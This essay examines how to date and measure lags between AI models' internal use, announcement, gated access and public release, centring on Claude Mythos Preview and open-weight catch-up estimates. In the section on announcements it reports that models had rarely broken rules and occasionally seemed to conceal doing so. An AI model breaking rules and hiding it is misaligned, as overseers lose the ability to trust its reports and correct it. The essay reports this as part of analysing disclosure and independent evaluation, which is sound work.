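Measuring the same jump by how far the model stands above the old trend makes the result less sensitive to the choice of date. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That line rises by only 1.6 points in 42 days, so dating Mythos Preview 42 days earlier would raise the gap from 5.8 to 7.4 points, or by about a quarter, whereas the same change triples the steeper slope.

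A lead measured in months is almost as robust to the choice of date. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Moving a model's date one day earlier adds one day to its lead, so an error of 42 days would change a 7-month lead to 8.4 or 5.6 months.

Later models suggest that this was a single jump and not the start of faster growth. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best snapshot of Mythos Preview, and found it about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. A gain of 2.4 points in the 63 days between the two announcements is 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. Counting from the start of Mythos Preview's internal use to Mythos 5's launch would give 8.3 points a year, which would look like a slowdown. The scores are uncertain by around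 4 points in each direction, so neither rate is very reliable on its own.

Anthropic later scored Claude Opus 5 at 162.1, statistically tied with Mythos 5, and did not interpret this as a further change in slope either.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Researchers also measure lags between companies, such as how far open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI calculated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average of four months.

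For each day, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest score on its index and finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than it. The number of days between the two dates is that day's gap. The gap grows by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model comes out and shrinks it. Epoch's result is the average of these daily gaps.

Epoch tests for "not clearly better" by redrawing its set of benchmark results at random many times, allowing repeats, and recalculating every model's score each time. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the older record-holder in at least 5% of these redraws. This test is lenient, since a model can pass it while probably still being weaker. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

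An earlier Epoch AI study put the gap at three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The increase from three to four months is smaller than the two-month difference between the lenient and strict tests, so a reader comparing figures from different articles needs to check which test each one used.

Epoch also compared scores directly and found that open-weight models were 8 points behind on average. It described that calculation as simple because "release dates are observed without uncertainty". This is right statistically, since the dates have no sampling error, but somebody had to choose them, and Epoch's own table has two for o3.

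The April 2025 version of o3 scores 147.27 there. The first open-weight model with a higher best estimate appears to be Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scores 148.22 and came out on 27 January 2026.

| Start of the count | End of the count | Days |
|---|---|---|
| o3's release, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5's release, 27 January 2026 | 286 |
| o3's announcement, 20 December 2024 | Kimi K2.5's release, 27 January 2026 | 403 |
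| o3's announcement, 20 December 2024 | Kimi K2.5's publication date, 2 February 2026 | 409 |

Someone who used Epoch's publication dates for both models would get 409 days without noticing that a choice had been made.

The 403-day figure is misleading because it counts from o3-preview in December but uses Epoch's score of 147.27, which is for the version released in April. If o3-preview would have scored higher on the index, as it did on ARC-AGI-1, Kimi K2.5 may not have matched it, in which case the catch-up time from December was longer than 403 days. If it would have scored lower, an earlier open-weight model may have matched it, making the catch-up time shorter.

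The count also uses different events for the two companies. It starts when OpenAI announced o3 and ends when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 for download, so it includes 117 days in which hardly anyone outside OpenAI could use o3. Moonshot presumably had Kimi K2.5 for some time before releasing it, but the count doesn't subtract that time. The 286 days run from release to release, so they measure both companies the same way.

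The definition of "caught up" can change the measured lag more than the choice of date does. The 25 July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scores 145.81, only 1.5 points below o3. It may well pass Epoch's lenient test, in which case the lag from o3's release is at most 100 days instead of 286. That reduction of at least 186 days is larger than the 117-day gap between o3's two dates.

Scores from different editions of the index aren't interchangeable either, because Epoch recalculates the whole scale as results come in. It gave o3 about 144 in the table that accompanied its 2025 estimate, three points less than in the later table. Comparing Qwen's newer score with o3's older one would make Qwen appear to overtake o3 in July 2025, although neither table contains that result.

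Epoch's day-by-day method makes the average lag less dependent on any one model's date. For 27 January 2026, the strict test measures the gap back to the last day when the world's best score was no higher than Kimi K2.5's 148.22. According to Epoch's table, that was 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150. The gap was therefore 174 days. Dating o3 to December or April would not change it, because it depends on GPT-5's release date.

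GPT-5's date does matter. METR had a checkpoint of it 28 days before release. If the question is how far open-weight models trail what closed companies have in private, the gap on 27 January was at least 202 days, assuming that the checkpoint was about as capable as the final model. The general rule is again a matter of addition:

lag behind private models = lag behind public models + time the closed company kept its model private

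If closed companies typically use a model for two months before releasing it, Epoch's four-month lag becomes six months. That is how far published open-weight models trail the models closed companies have in private. To measure the lag between the two groups' private models, one would subtract the time open-weight developers kept their own models private before release.

Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low for two reasons. Companies with closed models don't always release their strongest ones, and open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public tests.

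*How far behind are open models?* supports the second point with about 110 comparisons on 17 benchmarks. Each comparison measures the time from when a closed model first reaches some score on a test, such as 40%, to when an open-weight model first reaches the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

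Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Some of the extra lag on private tests may be an artefact. Testers often run the Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and the hosted copies sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one of the private tests, FrontierMath, which could make closed models seem to have reached a given level earlier than they did. Even so, the kind of test seems to change the lag by about four months, roughly as much as the choice between o3's announcement and its release.

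Each measured lag also needs a date. The 4.3-month lag could be assigned to September 2024, when the gap opened, or January 2025, when it closed. The analysis uses the closing date, which avoids underestimating recent lags. Suppose closed models passed five marks this year. Open-weight models have matched two of them, after 3 and 4 months, but have not matched the other three after 5, 6 and 7 months. If gaps are grouped by opening date, this year's completed gaps average 3.5 months, although the other three are already longer. Grouping by closing date instead measures how long the gaps closing now were open, and every gap in that group is complete.

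### Models that have not opened yet

Any average of the time between internal use and open access is at risk of the same error. In an invented example with five models, three opened to the public after 30, 40 and 60 days. The other two are still private after 105 and 120 days, so their lags are censored intervals, written 105+ and 120+.

The three finished lags have a median of 40 days, but using only those leaves out the slowest models. Treating 105 and 120 days as finished lags is also wrong, because both are still increasing.

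Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they usually solve it with the Kaplan-Meier method. For each day on which at least one model opened, the method calculates the share of the remaining private models that stayed private. Multiplying these shares together gives the proportion still private.

| Day | Models still private just before | Share that stayed private that day | Estimated share still private afterwards |
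|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 40 | 4 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 60 | 3 | 2/3 | 40% |

The median is the first day on which the share still private drops to half or below, which here is day 60. Including the two unfinished lags raises it from 40 days to 60.

In this example, sorting the five lags and taking the middle one also gives 60, because both unfinished lags are longer than all the finished ones. Kaplan-Meier is more useful when an unfinished lag is shorter than some of the finished ones. If 105+ were replaced with 35+, for a model that staff started using only five weeks ago, sorting the lags as if all were finished would give a median of 40. Kaplan-Meier counts the new model among those still private on day 30 but drops it before day 40, because nobody knows yet whether it will still be private then. After day 40 the estimated share still private is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, and the median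 is again 60.

In real cases, including models that have not yet opened to the public can have little effect on the median lag. Eight models discussed so far opened some time after their announcement: Argon, Carbon and Sol after 13 days each, Gemini Ultra after 64, Deep Think after 73, o3 after 117, DALL·E 2 after 175 and Sora after 298. Their median is 68.5 days. Adding Mythos Preview, which had still not opened by 5 December, 242 days after its announcement, raises the median only to 73. The median moved by half in the invented example, where two of the five cases were unfinished.

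Sometimes the method gives no median. If three of the five invented models were still private after more than 40 days, the estimated share still private would never fall below 60%. We could then say only that the median is longer than the longest wait so far. An average is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how long the slowest models will take, and their waits have not ended.

Kaplan-Meier also assumes that the unfinished models will open at about the same rate as finished ones did at the same age. That is plausible for a model in an ordinary preview, but not for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never planned to open. If neither of the two unfinished models ever opens, 40 days is the correct median for models that do open, and 60 is still the day by which more than half of all five had opened. A study should give both figures, along with the share of models that the developer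 has said it will keep closed.

No method of this kind can account for models that nobody outside the company has heard of. Mythos Preview appears in the data as an unfinished lag because Anthropic announced it, but a model that a company used for a year and then deleted without announcing it would be missing. Companies have little reason to announce models they never intend to sell, so the lags that outsiders can collect are probably shorter than the real ones.

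### Dating the ability instead of the model

For a model that may never open, one can measure the lag until any developer makes an equally capable model openly available. That lag can end even if the original model never opens. This method also avoids disputes about names, such as whether Fable 5 counts as Mythos.

The difficulty is that "equally capable" depends on the test, as these three comparisons with Mythos Preview show:

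| Test | First public model at about the same level | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated attack on a computer network | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 58 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | Fable 5, 9 June | 105 |
| ExploitBench, exploiting software flaws | None for ordinary users by 9 July | 135+ |

The first row is based on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How good is Mythos?* charts the average number of steps that each model completed in the attack and finds GPT-5.5 almost exactly level with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 is also four to five times cheaper per token, so an attacker with a fixed budget could let it work for longer. But this is just one exercise, and Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on Epoch's broader index of hacking ability and on ExploitBench.

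GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. If we ignore the safeguards and accept a near tie, the lag ended on 9 July, after 135 days, but it is still open if we measure what ordinary subscribers could do. The first row needs the same caution, since a subscriber may not get the performance that a model showed in a government laboratory.

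For overall ability, Anthropic's own index gives a date in June. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8, whose system card is dated 28 May, did not exceed Mythos Preview. The best estimate is that Mythos 5 did, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. The lag is therefore again 105 days, at least for work that the safeguards don't affect.

Anthropic warns that its index scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, because it added internal benchmarks and only a few tests and models connect the two sets of results. Comparing them directly anyway would end the measured lag much earlier. The best snapshot of Mythos Preview scores 158.9 on Anthropic's index and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 on Epoch's, which would suggest that the public had a model of about the same general ability by 23 April.

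Matching by ability is also biased. The first model to reach a given score has often had a slightly lucky run, and an earlier model that could have reached it is missed if nobody tested it. *How far behind are open models?* addresses the second problem by discarding a comparison if an untested model would probably have reached the score sooner. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the people running the study overruled some of them. A date found this way therefore depends partly on opinion, which is recorded for each case.

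The result also describes the whole industry rather than one company's conduct. The lag on the network attack was 58 days because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic had not widened access to Mythos Preview. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 a month later, the lag would have been a month longer even if Anthropic had done nothing differently.

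## Which date answers which question?

Each possible lag for Claude Mythos Preview answers a different question, so it helps to decide on the question before choosing a date.

| Question | Date to use | For Mythos Preview, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When could the model start speeding up its developer's research? | Internal use | 24 February |
| When could the public know about it? | Announcement or system card | 7 April |
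| When could selected defenders start using it? | Gated access | 7 April |
| When could people check the developer's claims? | First independent test | 8 May at the latest, when METR published a result for an early version |
| When could ordinary users, rivals and most misusers act? | Open access | Not by 5 December, though Fable 5, with its hacking abilities blocked, opened on 9 June |

### Can an announcement warn people about a model they can't use?

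Almost none of the people who read the Mythos Preview system card in April could try the model, but they could still learn a lot about it. Anthropic described the model's hacking abilities, as well as problems that customers might never have noticed. Its models had rarely, but clearly, broken rules and, even more rarely, had seemed to cover this up. Late in the evaluation, staff had found oversights that could have led them to underestimate what a model could do.

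A security manager who hears that an AI model can now break into poorly defended networks can install overdue updates and restrict staff accounts without using the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* recommends roughly these measures.

Governments reacted too. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* credits Mythos with significantly shifting the Trump administration's AI policy, which had been to regulate very lightly. The executive order on early government testing came 56 days after the announcement and a week before the public could use Fable 5. Mythos may not be the only cause, since the administration had also just clashed publicly with Anthropic over the military use of Claude.

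The announcement date is therefore a fair choice for when the public could know about a model, if the developer describes what the model can do. Google's statement in May 2023 that it was training Gemini wouldn't qualify. If the system card comes out after the announcement, the card's date is better for any information that appears only there.

### How outsiders checked the claims about Mythos

In April, though, readers mostly had to take Anthropic's word for all this. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected hype and complained that "you can’t evaluate it yourself". The podcast host Rob Wiblin's organisation had posted an explainer video within days of the announcement, which some critics found alarmist. Wiblin replied to them in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, putting the odds that people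 had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50.

On 11 June, 65 days after the announcement, Epoch AI published a review of all the public evidence it could find. It distinguished discovering a flaw in software from exploiting a known flaw, for example by working out exactly which input will let an attacker run their own code. People had tended to confuse these two skills. An attacker needs both, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

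For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using scores published by other organisations, including the AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic itself. On this index, Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The interval for GPT-5.5 was 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap, but Epoch considered the evidence for a big jump unambiguous.

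No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws, so Epoch counted the flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded publicly. The number of serious ones was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Several partners also praised the model. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

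That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The free credits also meant that the partners weren't neutral. One of the hardest cases was curl, a heavily checked piece of software that people had already scanned with other AI tools. Its maintainers got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that its advantage over earlier models was unclear. It probably raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

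So two months after the announcement, outsiders could confirm only half of Anthropic's claim. With open access, anyone could have given Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and code and counted what each found. Partners could have run this comparison, but the public had to wait for them to do so and publish the results.

It also took time to establish which model people were arguing about. According to Epoch, some of the benchmark results came from the early internal checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. People who saw little difference between the two models may therefore have been right.

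The AI Security Institute's tests seem to show the same thing. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but it failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower. Epoch reports that the April version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so the institute had probably tested an earlier checkpoint the first time. GPT-5.5 nearly tied with Mythos Preview on the 32-step attack, but that comparison may also have used the earlier checkpoint.

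The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview directly, but the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Some claims are much easier than others to check without access to the model. Mills reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased research version of Claude. Mathematicians can make sure a proof is right by checking it line by line, without using the model that wrote it, though they can't tell from the proof how many failed attempts came before it or how much the mathematician helped.

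The date for "when could people check this?" is the day an independent tester published results for the relevant version, or the day the developer published something people could verify themselves. For o3's puzzle scores, that was the day of the announcement, because ARC Prize had run the test. The day a tester first logged in is too early, because the public can't learn from a test until its results are published.

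### Open access and gradual deployment

OpenAI has long argued that society adapts best if companies widen access to their models step by step. According to its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, and regulate it while the stakes are fairly low.

OpenAI came to this view after holding back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company then expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump, so great caution about each early system seemed sensible. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced and writes that society needs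 time to "contend with each successive level of AI capability".

The argument depends on open access. Teachers can't learn how a model affects homework from a benchmark score, and a developer whose only users are twenty chosen customers can't learn about misuse it hasn't imagined. If the model is openly available only on an expensive plan, the open access date may be too early for questions about households, and the date the model reached the free plan is better.

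Gated access weakens the optimistic argument. As Leicht points out in *Cut off*, that argument assumed that defenders would get important abilities before attackers and that companies would compete using the same models. But security start-ups and companies in allied countries found mostly large American corporations on Anthropic's published list of Mythos partners. A company on the list could start adapting on 7 April, while a competitor that wasn't on it could only read about the model.

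Gating can also make the next public step larger. Suppose a company's best model gains 3 points on some index every two months. Releasing each model would give the public three steps of 3 points in six months. If the company keeps the first two private and releases only the third, the public sees a single step of 9 points, which is closer to the sudden jump OpenAI wanted to avoid.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the summer of 2026, tentatively advises companies not to delay public access unless they also slow development and internal use. It argues that a model working on its successor inside a company may do more lasting damage than one the public can use, so holding back only the public version leaves the greater danger in place. It also argues that giving access to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release.

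The same post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also suggests that the biggest drawback of public access may be that rivals can use a model in their own AI research or train on its answers. Both points support using the date of public access as the date when rivals and misusers could act. Some could act earlier, because people can also steal or leak a private model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

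Delaney and Acharya also think the private period is useful as an "adaptation buffer" for defenders, like the one Anthropic's Mythos partners got seven months later. The buffer is measured by counting the days from gated access to open access. Testing OpenAI's argument would instead require looking at what happens after the public gets the model.

OpenAI has written that it may limit some future models to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies that a model has developed. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports wider "trusted access" to AI tools for defending against hackers. The company's case for gradual deployment is still a good reason to record open access dates, but some models may never have one.

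### Internal use and the developer's own research

A model can help build its successor as soon as researchers inside the company can use it, even if the company has not announced it. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, expect that within a few years, AI that does AI research will determine the pace of progress. If they are right, the date of first internal use will matter increasingly.

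There is some evidence that this has begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The period includes the jump to Mythos Preview, which alone could have raised the average a lot.

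In April, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's unusually large gains to factors other than AI-assisted research, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

The internal use date shows when such help could begin, but not how much difference it made. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a reported fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI helped as much as making every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings. The post calls this very unlikely. A study of how much AI speeds up research therefore needs a measure of output as well as a date.

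Outsiders also learn about this stage late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on 5 November, so anyone who used that date for the possible crossing would be almost four months late.

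### How far ahead are the private models?

Writers disagree about how large a lead companies have over the public. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, think it was small in the spring of 2026. They argue that competition now pushes companies to open models to the public fairly soon after training and testing them, so employees don't learn about new capabilities much faster than outsiders. They treat o1, which OpenAI kept secret for about ten months, as an example from a less competitive time.

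In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya described a "hidden frontier" of systems considerably ahead of anything the public can use. They write that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models spend months inside the companies that develop them before release. Their leading example is OpenAI's olympiad model.

Much of this disagreement comes from counting different periods. Buck and Anders start counting after the company has finished training and testing, while Delaney and Acharya include the testing. If staff start using a model on 1 March, testing ends on 15 May and the public gets the model on 25 May, Buck and Anders could correctly say that the company released it 10 days after testing ended, and Delaney and Acharya could correctly say that it had been internal for 85 days.

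They also use different end dates. Buck and Anders focus on what outsiders know. They note in a footnote that Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after internal use began (it was actually 42 days), which for them closed most of the information gap. Delaney and Acharya focus on who has the model, and by that standard the gap stayed open.

| Model and start of the count | Until outsiders had results | Until the public had the model |
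|---|---|---|
| o1, from November 2023 | About 10 months | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model, from its announcement | 0 days | More than 40 days when Delaney and Acharya wrote |
| Mythos Preview, from internal use | 42 days | More than 284 days |

OpenAI published o1's results and opened access to it in the same month, so by either standard it was hidden for a long time. The olympiad model was hidden only in the sense that people couldn't use it, since OpenAI had publicly described what it could do. If both sides used the same end date, they would probably agree about most of these cases.

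Some disagreement about facts would remain, mainly about how much better the private models are. Brinton used METR's chart to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index, or 5.4 after allowing for the days when Fable 5 was offline. Five points is about 4.4 months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, or about 2.2 months at twice that pace.

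Buck and Anders' estimate of 2.5 months of foresight is within that range, but it covers more than models. They consider inside knowledge of a company's safety methods more important than early knowledge of its models. A commenter on their post objected that people inside a company may work on a promising idea for years before anyone knows it will succeed, and release dates can't measure that kind of lead.

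More recent reports suggest a larger gap. In November, people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, but the article gives no scores or dates for most of the models. Brinton's comparison stops in September, so the gap may have widened since, or the sources may have described a similar gap in stronger words.

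Forecasts of the lead also differ. Buck and Anders expected it to shrink at first under competitive pressure, then grow if one company pulled ahead by using AI in its research. Patel expects the lead to grow, partly because the same delay hides more progress when progress is faster. A 60-day delay hides 2.2 points of progress at 13.6 points a year and 4.5 points at twice that pace.

*Model access for third parties*, written in the first months of the Mythos affair, said that models of that generation could plausibly be the last that companies released widely. Companies have since released newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, so the strongest version of that prediction was wrong. But Anthropic's pause on general release makes the underlying concern harder to dismiss.

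### A rule for reporting a lag

Anyone who publishes a lag should name the events that start and end the count, and say which version of the model was available at each and who had access to it. "Mythos stayed private for 105 days" leaves out most of this. A fuller version is "Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public could use Claude Fable 5, a newer model with its hacking abilities blocked, from 9 June, 105 days later."

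If the date internal use began is unknown, it is better to say so and give a minimum lag: "METR, an outside tester, received a checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI opened the final version to the public on 7 August. OpenAI has not said when internal use began, so the lag between internal use and public release was probably at least 28 days."

The same form works for a model that isn't open to the public: "Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and approved partners got a later version on 7 April. By 5 December, 284 days after staff began using it, the public still had no access, and Anthropic had announced no plan to provide it."
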